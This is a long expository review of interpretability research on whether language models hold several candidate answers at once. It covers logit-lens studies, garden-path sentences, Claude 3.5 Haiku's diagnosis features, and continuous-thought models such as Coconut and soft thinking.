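Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied questions with several correct answers. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. Asked about China, for example, both models answered Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The analysis covers only lists with three correct answers:

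| Topic | Questions | Llama correct | Mistral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 | 116 |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 | 206 |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 | 965 |

Yan and Jia applied the unembedding to the output of each attention and feed-forward layer just before each answer. A positive logit for "Shanghai" indicates that the layer promotes the word, and a negative logit indicates that the layer suppresses it.

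In the middle layers, attention copies the subject, such as "China", to the position where the next answer is due. The feed-forward layers then promote all three answers, including any that the model has already written. Starting around layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowers their logits, and the feed-forward layers strengthen the effect. When the second city is due, the model therefore promotes "Beijing", which it has already written, before suppressing it.

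Two tests traced the suppression to the earlier answers. Decoding only the information that attention carried from those answers gave them negative logits. Blocking attention to them also removed some of the suppression in the feed-forward layers. In another test, Yan and Jia added noise to either the subject or the earlier answers, then restored parts of the network to their normal state. In both cases, the most effective restorations raised the probability of the right answer by around 0.55, so the model needs information from both the subject and the earlier answers.

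Here, suppression rules out answers that are already on the list. In an invented example, the feed-forward layers give "Beijing" a logit of 6, "Shanghai" 5 and "Guangzhou" 4. "Beijing" is already on the list, so suppression subtracts 4 from its logit, and "Shanghai" wins with 5. "Beijing" would have lost the same 4 if "Shanghai" had been at 1. The suppression comes from a word in the text and doesn't depend on the strength of any rival, though it may look like inhibition between candidates. The softmax then compares the remaining answers.

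The study doesn't explain why "Shanghai" comes before "Guangzhou". In the last layers, attention gives the largest boost to whichever answer the model is about to write, but Yan and Jia don't trace where this preference comes from. It may just reflect how familiar each city is.

The two stages also seem to overlap. When the researchers blocked attention to an earlier answer, the feed-forward layers promoted the new answers less, so attention to a city already listed helps promote the remaining ones. Attention heads that often promote answers also tend to suppress them often.

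The study measured only the answers the model went on to write, so it doesn't show how many other cities the feed-forward layers promoted. The three cities may also all come from a single representation of Chinese cities, much as the animal names did in the word-list experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results rely mostly on the logit lens and on one wording of the question for each model and topic.

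When the model is about to write the first city, it already promotes "Shanghai", which it will write several tokens later. But it promotes "Shanghai" as a possible next word, and nothing suggests that it has already chosen to list the city second. Excluding words already in the text could easily apply to poetry, for instance by stopping a couplet from rhyming "fright" with "fright". It could not help a model choose between "night" and "light", since neither is in the text yet.

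### Early leaders and late winners

The ranking of possible next tokens changes from layer to layer. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) asked when each place in the ranking becomes final. They applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL, an older 48-layer model, on 60,000 tokens of news text. First place tended to become final before second place, second before third, and so on up to fifth.

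The network may work through a series of tasks, picking the best token and then moving on to the next best. A simple classifier predicted from a hidden state which place in this ranking the network was working on, with 91.4% accuracy compared with 20% by chance.

An untrained GPT2-XL with random weights showed the same order for the first four places. Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the order is inherent in the architecture, but some of it also follows from the definition. If "toy" and "ball" swap first and second place, both places change at once, so second place can hardly become final before first place does. The gaps between logits may matter too. If the first token is further ahead of the second than the fourth is of the fifth, small changes in late layers will reorder the lower places more often.

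An intervention experiment doesn't resolve this. The researchers chose pairs of positions in the same text where GPT2-XL predicted the same next word, such as "artist", but the prediction became final at different layers, such as 25 and 40. When they copied the state from layer 25 at the first position into the next layer at the second, "artist" usually became final there. States from before layer 25 almost never had this effect. The researchers take this as evidence of a switch from one task to the next. But the copied state replaced everything at that position and already had "artist" firmly in the lead, so one would expect the lead to last.

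When the model's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if it had become final at least seven layers before the end, but only 17% of the time if it became final in the last layer. A second choice that becomes final early is therefore often a plausible alternative, but this doesn't show that the network compared it with the first choice.

In a follow-up study, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) gave four open models questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the letters A to D. They found a clearer division between two stages. The permitted answers rose to the top of the ranking within roughly the first half of the network, and the winner emerged from among them later. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading letter kept changing across the layers. On questions about whether a text was positive or negative, "positive" led on average until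 the last layer.

Gupta and colleagues read these rankings with the tuned lens, which could distort the timing. To check, they took a hidden state from a positive-or-negative question and put it into the same layer during a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but past a transition point it answered "positive" or "negative".

This is good evidence that the model narrows down the answers before it chooses one. It is weaker evidence about how the model chooses, although Gupta and colleagues describe the later layers as reasoning between the options. Each prompt included four worked examples, so the earlier layers may represent only that the answer must be a letter, which any lens would show as several letters. To choose correctly, the model must evaluate the options somewhere, but it may do this where it reads each option and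 pass only the result to the last position. Another model seemed to do this with the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, since some of its features were active on the correct option.

The same study examined three-token answers from Pythia-6.9B, such as "New York City". The first token reached the top of the ranking around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The model may therefore largely choose the full name while producing its first token. But "York" is also easier to predict after "New", and the result doesn't show whether the model held any other candidate names.

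### Two readings of one sentence

"After the politician signed the bill" should be followed by a comma if the politician signed the bill, but the next word could be "was" if "the bill" begins a new clause. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence because readers tend to follow the first reading and then have to back up when it proves wrong.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for both readings in Pythia-70m, a very small model, and in Gemma-2-2b. They started with 72 sentences of three types, then dropped one type because the next tokens they measured were too unlikely after it. They found sparse features in Pythia for objects, subjects and the ends of clauses. At "bill", they turned the subject features up and the object features off, and adjusted the features for ends of clauses to match.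 Pythia then preferred "was" to the comma. Changing random features did not have this effect.

In unaltered sentences, features for both readings were active, with average activations from 0.27 to 0.41. Averaged over many sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active. At least some sentences must therefore have activated features for both readings, because if each sentence had activated features for only one, the two average shares could add up to no more than 100%.

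Probes trained to recover grammatical structure also gave both readings a moderate probability at every layer except the last. But split probabilities from a probe are only weak evidence that the model represents both readings.

The features Hanna and Mueller found are only part of the mechanism. They tested how well these features alone reproduced the full model's preference. The scores were 0.20 for one sentence type and 3.48 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match. Their experiments also always changed the two readings in opposite directions at the same time, so they don't show whether one reading weakens the other. Hanna and Mueller say it is unclear whether models adjudicate between the two. A direct test would turn down only the object features, in steps, and measure the subject features.

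Researchers used follow-up questions to look for signs that a model returns to the two readings later. Gemma-2-2b answered 83% of the questions correctly for one type of sentence and 71% for the other. Answering correctly required the right reading, but the features behind the model's answers barely overlapped with those that had represented the readings earlier.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, used models in which the number of readings is a setting. Their networks predict the next word from an explicit grammatical analysis, or parse, of the sentence so far. A search program keeps the k most probable parses after each word and discards the others. The probability of the next word is a weighted average over the parses that remain:

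P(next word) = Σ P(next word | parse) × P(parse).

Ranking and discarding parses involves comparing them, because whether a parse survives depends on how probable the others are. Averaging them doesn't require a comparison, since each parse adds its share independently. An ordinary language model could therefore use several readings through something like averaging without ranking them.

Timkey and colleagues varied k, the number of readings a model could keep, from 1 to 1,000. They wanted to see whether people find garden-path sentences hard because they keep track of fewer readings than language models do. Reducing k raised the models' surprisal where a sentence took its unexpected turn, but by far too little to explain how much people slow down there. Surprisal is therefore a poor guide to how many readings a model holds.

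Each of the two readings limits the rest of the sentence, not just the next word, so they resemble a rhyme scheme more than a pair of rhyme words. Hanna and Mueller's results suggest that a model can hold two competing constraints at once, each compatible with many continuations.

### Several intermediate answers in parallel

To give the first letter of a banana's colour, a model might first retrieve "yellow", but bananas can also be green or brown. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, argue that models carry several such intermediate answers forward in parallel, so that "yellow", "brown" and "green" activate "y", "b" and "g".

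They tested this mainly on 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, in four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. There were 14 types of question, such as the calling code of the country where someone was born. The researchers used the logit lens to read the logits of 117 countries at each layer, then fitted a linear model that predicts the logits of the final answers:

final answers ≈ Q × countries.

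Q is a table of weights that depends on the type of question but not on the person. From about two-thirds of the way through the networks, the country logits explained more than half of the variance in the final answers on average. For the first digit of calling codes in Llama-2-13B, they explained 86%. The countries with the highest logits also tended to correspond to the final answers with the highest logits.

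These results could also arise without parallel paths. If a hidden state represents only Spain, the logit lens may also show Portugal, because similar countries are likely to have similar directions. For the same reason, the lens may show Lisbon to some degree when the state represents only Madrid. The two rankings would then match even if the network held one item at each stage. The result for calling codes is especially open to this objection, since the first digit mostly depends on the region of the world. A state that encoded only "Europe" would narrow the first digit down to 3 or 4.

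First letters are a better test because similar fruits don't usually have similar names. Shalev and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B about the favourite fruits and vegetables of 1,000 celebrities, which the model was unlikely to know. The intermediate answers explained 28% of the variance in first letters for fruits and 41% for vegetables. This suggests that the model carries more than one possibility forward when it has to guess, but the connection is fairly weak. When the researchers tried their original questions on invented people, weights fitted to real celebrities still explained more than 30% of the variance on average, so the link between intermediate and final answers doesn't depend on the model knowing the person.

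Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test causality directly. Lindsey and colleagues found causal evidence for a single intermediate answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it answered Sacramento when they replaced its "Texas" features with "California" features. To establish parallel paths, researchers would have to weaken "brown" alone and check that "b" falls while "y" and "g" do not.

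Later work suggests that intermediate answers do not always come first. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-J-6B and Llama-3-8B questions with up to four steps. They copied hidden states into another prompt and checked which answers the model then produced. On four-step questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate answer was readable at the subject only from layer 5.6. Readings from such early layers are noisy, but the order held when Liu and colleagues filtered out suspicious outputs.

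They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers extract the relevant ones. They found no reversal on two-step questions, so their results don't contradict those of Shalev and colleagues. But their results make it more plausible that a network recalls intermediate and final answers together. If it does, the two could be correlated without one producing the other.

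If the linear model is roughly right, it is also evidence against comparison between the candidates. Each country would add a fixed share to the final logits, however strong the other countries were, so several intermediate answers could influence the output without affecting one another. Nobody has fitted such a linear model to couplets.

### Declining to answer, and rival diagnoses

Inhibition is clear in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer, which are active by default. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan's sport but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

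This inhibition affects whether the model answers or declines, but it works in one direction and between general kinds of response. A feature for recognising a name doesn't represent "basketball" or any other answer, and activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The result shows that Haiku can suppress one kind of response before the output, but not whether it ever suppresses one specific word in favour of another.

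The medical example in the same study has more specific candidates. In the prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The question is which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

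Features for preeclampsia were active even though the word doesn't appear in the prompt, and pregnancy and blood pressure contributed most to them. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, features for its symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely question changed to one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

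As with "rabbit" and "habit", the change in output doesn't show whether preeclampsia had been suppressing the other diagnosis. This case differs from most of the others because the model may write the diagnosis later as well as use it to choose its next words. Haiku did name preeclampsia when it later explained its question, but the experiment measured only the effect on the question, so it doesn't show that the early representation caused the later word.

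Another medical prompt comes closer to testing whether the model weighs two diagnoses. It describes a 45-year-old man with fatigue, mild shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggests asking about chest pain. That question helps to distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Features for both conditions were active and contributed to this suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had considered how likely chest pain would be under each diagnosis.

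A model could produce the same question by simply adding up the support for each symptom. Suppose that two diagnoses have strengths of 2.0 and 1.5 and that each adds its full strength to all of its symptoms. A symptom that both conditions cause would score 3.5, and one that only the first causes would score 2.0. Adding up the support would lead to a question about the shared symptom, even though the answer would do little to tell the conditions apart. Comparing the diagnoses would lead to a question about a symptom that only one of them causes. Researchers could look for patients for whom these two rules lead to different questions and see which question the model produces.

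## Models that carry several reasoning branches in one vector

For part of their reasoning, some experimental language models use their last hidden state as the next input instead of turning it into a token. If that hidden state represents three possible next steps, all three can enter the next forward pass.

### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known of these models, Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). An ordinary model uses hₜ, the last layer's hidden state at position t, to pick a token, then looks up that token's vector as the input for position t + 1. Coconut uses hₜ itself as the input. After a fixed number of these thought vectors, six in the main experiments, it goes back to writing text.

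The model started as GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and was trained on questions with written solutions. In the first stage it learned to write out every step. Each later stage replaced one more step, beginning from the start of the solution, with thought vectors, and the model had to write the remaining text. Training penalised only errors in that text, so a thought vector has to help the model write it but doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaces.

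The main test, ProsQA, uses invented categories. A problem lists facts such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus" and asks which of two categories Alex belongs to. The facts form a graph of one-way connections, with a correct path of three to six steps and many side branches. Hao and colleagues also tested grade-school arithmetic:

| Version of GPT-2 | Graph questions correct | Arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|
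| Written reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Same curriculum, fixed "pause" tokens instead of thought vectors | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Same curriculum, nothing in place of the removed steps | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Thought vectors without the gradual curriculum | 76.1% | 14.4% |
| Trained on answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |

Coconut beat written reasoning on the graph questions by almost 20 percentage points. But a model trained with the same curriculum and no thought vectors did nearly as well, so most of the gain must come from the curriculum. The thought vectors made a clear difference only in arithmetic, where written reasoning still beat Coconut.

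### Probabilities that resemble a value estimate

Hao and colleagues tested how Coconut treats rival branches by stopping the thought vectors early, making the model continue in writing, and recording the probability of each category it might name next. In one problem, Alex belongs directly to four categories. After one thought vector, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which can be reached through "grimpus" but not through "lempus".

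Hao and colleagues interpret these probabilities as an implicit value function, which estimates how likely each node is to lead to the right answer. Across the test set, nodes near the end of a path tended to get high values if they led to the answer and low values if they didn't. Values for nodes further from the end were less clearly high or low. The probability was also spread more widely after the first thought vector than after the second. They compare this to a breadth-first search, which extends all branches by a step before going deeper.

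The training explains why the probabilities resemble values. In the written solutions, the next node always lies on a path to the answer, so a well-trained model's probability for "grimpus" is its estimate of how likely "grimpus" is to lie on that path. Any model that learned to predict these solutions would produce these estimates, whether or not it searched. As with the spread of a probe's predictions, a probability of 0.33 may reflect uncertainty about one path rather than several stored paths.

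The move from "lempus" to "rorpus" doesn't show that the first vector held "grimpus" as an alternative either. The model can still attend to the whole question at the second step, so it could have found "rorpus" in the question.

### A search frontier as a sum of vectors

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can run such a search in its thought vectors. They assume that each node v has its own vector **u**ᵥ of length one, and that all these vectors are perpendicular. If V꜀ is the set of nodes that the search can reach from the start within c steps, the thought vector after c steps is

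**t**꜀ = (1/√|V꜀|) Σ **u**ᵥ, summed over all v in V꜀.

The vector thus holds every node reached so far, including the newest ones, which form the search's frontier.

The first layer stores the two ends of each connection together at one token position. In the second layer, the thought vector attends to every connection that starts at a node it already contains, which adds the nodes at the other ends. A feed-forward network then removes any node whose weight is below a small threshold and gives the rest equal weights. Finally, the network rescales the vector to length one.

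Suppose a graph has five nodes and the connections A→B, A→C, C→D and E→B. The question is whether A leads to D or to E. Ignoring the small amount of attention that goes elsewhere, two steps are enough:

| Step | Connections that match | Vector after attention | Vector after filtering and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | **a** |
| 1 | A→B, A→C | **a** + 0.5**b** + 0.5**c** | 0.58(**a** + **b** + **c**) |
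| 2 | A→B, A→C, C→D | 0.58**a** + 0.91**b** + 0.91**c** + 0.33**d** | 0.5(**a** + **b** + **c** + **d**) |

The model measures how much of each candidate the final vector contains by taking their dot product. This is 0.5 for **d** and 0 for **e**, so the model answers D. A model that reasoned in writing would have had to name B or C first, and naming B would have led it to a dead end.

This method never needs more steps than the greatest distance between two connected nodes. For written reasoning, the best known construction with a fixed number of layers needs on the order of n² steps for n nodes, though Zhu and colleagues haven't proved that written reasoning needs that many.

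The final vector, 0.5(**a** + **b** + **c** + **d**), encodes which nodes the search reached but not how it reached them, such as reaching D through C. The nodes are enough to answer the question, but the model would have to consult the graph again to write out the path.

The branches also don't compete. The filter checks each node separately, so B stays in the vector however strong C is. Their weights fall from 0.58 to 0.5 only because the vector has to keep the same length. If an experimenter deleted B from the final vector and the network rescaled it, the other nodes would rise to 0.58, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that B had been inhibiting them. On the scale of five grades, the branches are only co-active. The last step counts as evaluation, but it evaluates the two answers in the question rather than the branches, because each answer's score depends on whether the search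 has reached it.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on graph questions with solutions three or four steps long. It was almost always right, while models with written reasoning scored about 75% at the same size and 83% with 12 layers. At the first step, the two-layer model gave connections from nodes already reached an average attention score of 2.12, and the others 0.04. Its thought vectors were also more similar to the nodes already reached than to the rest, as expected from the construction.

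Unlike in the construction, the nodes had unequal weights, and those on the correct path had the largest. The pattern was similar when Zhu and colleagues trained the model to name a random frontier node instead, which suggests that it doesn't come only from training on solutions that always followed the correct path. They do not explain this preference. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, analyses how training produces such mixed states. *MUX* (2026) describes a method that trains the vector directly to represent an equal mixture of the frontier nodes.

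### Ordinary models given a blend of words

A method called soft thinking feeds mixed vectors to ordinary models without any further training. If the model gives token k a probability of pₖ, and **e**ₖ is that token's input vector, the next input is

Σ pₖ **e**ₖ.

A model undecided between two words could then receive a mix of both, such as 0.6 of one and 0.4 of the other. If it could follow both, it would explore two lines of reasoning in a single run.

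Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that models mostly don't carry several reasoning branches in one vector. They tested three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The models' average scores were 72.1, 80.1 and 79.2 with soft thinking, and 78.5, 82.4 and 83.0 with ordinary sampling.

To find out why, they examined nearly a million steps from one of the models, QwQ-32B, as it worked on competition mathematics. At each step they ran the model on three inputs: the blend, its strongest token alone, and its second-strongest token alone. The blend's predictions were usually almost identical to the strongest token's and often had almost nothing in common with the second-strongest token's.

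This is less surprising than it sounds, because most blends contain very little of the second token. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) measured the mixing weights in the same model and found an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about that of a 95-to-5 split between two tokens.

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues is therefore more informative. They picked steps where the top two tokens led to different continuations and set the tokens' weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. Using the logit lens, they found that both tokens' continuations became more prominent over the first two or three layers. After that, the stronger token's continuations dominated and the weaker token's faded. They conclude that the forward pass prunes the weaker path.

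The result is good evidence that a moderate lead at the input becomes a large one by the output, but it doesn't show that one path suppresses the other. Wu and colleagues counted how many of the weaker token's predictions appeared among the blend's top ten, and a prediction can drop out of the top ten because others rise faster. The logit lens is also least reliable in the early layers, where both paths seemed to be present.

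Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary training causes the narrowing. They gave Pythia-1B equal blends of randomly chosen tokens and found that, in the last layers, its predictions became sharply concentrated on very few tokens. An untrained copy did not show this effect, which grew gradually during training. However, the last layers have to predict the next token, and a state that strongly favors one next token can still carry information about later ones.

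### Removing the thought vectors

Unlike soft thinking, Coconut includes training, which gives the model a chance to learn how to use mixed vectors. Several groups tested in 2026 whether it does. The simplest test is to remove the thought vectors from a trained model and ask for the answer straight away. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran this test, as did Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, instead added random noise much larger than the thought vectors, just before the answer.

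| Study | Coconut model | Graph questions, before and after | Arithmetic, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | GPT-2 | 99.0%, 99.0% | not reported |
| Aswal and colleagues | GPT-2 | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| Cui and colleagues | GPT-2 | 97.8%, 89.0% | 34.1%, 3.8% |
| Cui and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4%, 99.4% | 37.0%, 20.6% |

The models hardly need their thought vectors for the graph questions, which Hao and colleagues designed to require search. The same noise reduced the accuracy of GPT-2 with written reasoning from 81% to zero. An earlier study, *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), similarly concluded that Coconut's thought vectors act mainly as placeholders.

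A model might use its thought vectors when it has them and fall back on another method when it doesn't. Aswal and colleagues checked for this by running Coconut on a question with a different answer and then restoring parts of the original run. On graph questions, restoring the thought vectors did almost nothing to bring back the original answer, but restoring the question's hidden states had a strong effect. On arithmetic questions, restoring all the thought vectors together worked best.

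Coconut's advantage over a model trained only on answers seems to come from the written solutions in its training data. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained each model to answer directly, to reason in writing and to use thought vectors, so that all three modes learned from the same data. On graph questions, Coconut did exactly as well when it answered directly as when it used thought vectors.

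The apparent search may not depend on the feedback loop either. Aswal and colleagues repeated the analysis of next-step probabilities on a model trained on Coconut's curriculum, but with fixed pause tokens instead of thought vectors. This model can't pass a mixed vector from one step to the next, yet it showed the same pattern of growing confidence in the correct nodes. Most of the probability was on nodes that led to the answer, so there was little sign of rival branches.

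### Many possible answers in arithmetic

Arithmetic is a better place to look for several branches, since the models do use their thought vectors there. Cui and colleagues had an improved version of Coconut take one step with a thought vector, then finish the solution in writing 100 times with random sampling. The 100 solutions contained an average of 18.75 different next steps, compared with 3.68 when the first step was in writing.

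At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 82% of problems after a thought vector, compared with 62% after a written step. But the most common answer was correct about 44% of the time in both cases. If the vector did hold several solutions, the model was no better at picking the right one. The variety of answers may also come from a vague state that leads to many different guesses, some of them right by luck. When Aswal and colleagues read arithmetic thought vectors with the logit lens, they rarely found two different intermediate results in one vector.

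The number of different next steps rose slightly after the second thought vector and then fell. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the model prunes branches, since a breadth-first search should keep accumulating them. But a nearly finished calculation may simply have fewer sensible next steps.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested Coconut and a related model on yes-or-no questions to which the models gave both answers when sampled repeatedly. At each thought vector, they recorded the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, which is high when neither answer dominates. This probability was low from the start when they used a standard answer template, but with a different prompt for reading the vector, it stayed higher until it dropped at the last step. Li and colleagues conclude that alternatives can remain available after the output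 has begun to favour one. But as with "profit" and "loss" in the algebra question, an even split in probability doesn't show that the state represents both answers.

### Models trained from scratch

Results differ for small models that never had ordinary language training. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a two-layer Coconut model from scratch on graphs, removing its thought vectors cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Readings of the thought vectors favoured the correct next node but also gave substantial probability to its wrong neighbours.

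The size of the drop is difficult to interpret. Guessing between the two answers in the question would score 50%, so 13.8% suggests that the model was no longer choosing sensibly between them. In training, each number of thought vectors corresponded to a different node on the path, so removing the vectors may have changed which node the model tried to name. Uncertainty about the next node could also explain the probability the model assigned to the wrong neighbours.

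Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, provide stronger evidence that a model can search with its thought vectors. They trained five versions of a four-layer model on graphs with paths of three to six steps, then tested them on paths of seven to twelve. Two versions used thought vectors and learned only from questions and answers. These did best on the longer paths, and the version with written reasoning did worst. It tended to pick a first step to a node with few incoming and many outgoing connections, a choice that was often right in the training graphs.

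One version had to answer from its six thought vectors, without access to the question. Cheng and Zhang gave it pairs of graphs that differed by a swap of two connections, which made the start lead to the other answer. They then copied one thought vector from the second graph's run into the first's. When the swap was near the start of the path, copying an early vector could change the answer. When the swap was deeper, only copying later vectors had an effect, as one would expect if the search moves outwards step by step. For a swap halfway along an eight-step path, copying the most effective vector made the model give the other graph's answer 70 percentage points more often.

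This is causal evidence of a search, but it doesn't show directly that the search carries several branches, because the transplants changed only the path to the answer, not the side branches. The evidence for side branches is only a correlation between the similarity of thought vectors and the similarity of whole frontiers. A direct test would remove one side branch from a thought vector and check whether the others survived.

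Cheng and Zhang also tested how the model uses the result of the search. In one test, they replaced the part of the attention computation that depends on the current thought vector with the same part from a search that began at the start of the other path. In another, they swapped the information that attention uses to match the two candidate answers. Either change alone weakened the correct answer, but making both changes restored it. The model therefore seems to evaluate the two candidates by comparing them with what the search has reached, as the two-layer construction does.

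### What carries over to ordinary models

The two-layer construction proves that a transformer can hold several branches in one vector and extend them all at once. Whether a trained model does so depends on its training. Without thought vectors, the accuracy of the 12-layer models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch fell from 91.2% to 34.1%, while the fine-tuned GPT-2, which is about the same size, lost no accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of model read the graphs in different formats and followed different curricula. Training on written reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent a model from holding several branches, since small models that first learned to solve the graphs in writing still showed signs of doing so afterwards.

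All these systems spread the work over several forward passes. Each thought vector takes another pass and carries the output of the last layer back to the first. In an ordinary model, only a written token returns to the first layer. If an ordinary model compares two rhyme words at a line break, before it writes anything more, it must do so in a single pass, so success with six thought vectors is little evidence that an ordinary model can make this comparison.

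The failures don't carry over directly either. Soft thinking gives a model blended inputs that it wasn't trained on, so the response shows how the model processes a blend supplied from outside, not what it can build internally. Claude 3.5 Haiku received only ordinary tokens, and its hidden state at the line break still had features for both "rabbit" and "habit". Small models trained in the ordinary way on graph routes likewise carried more information about an unused correct route than about a dead end.
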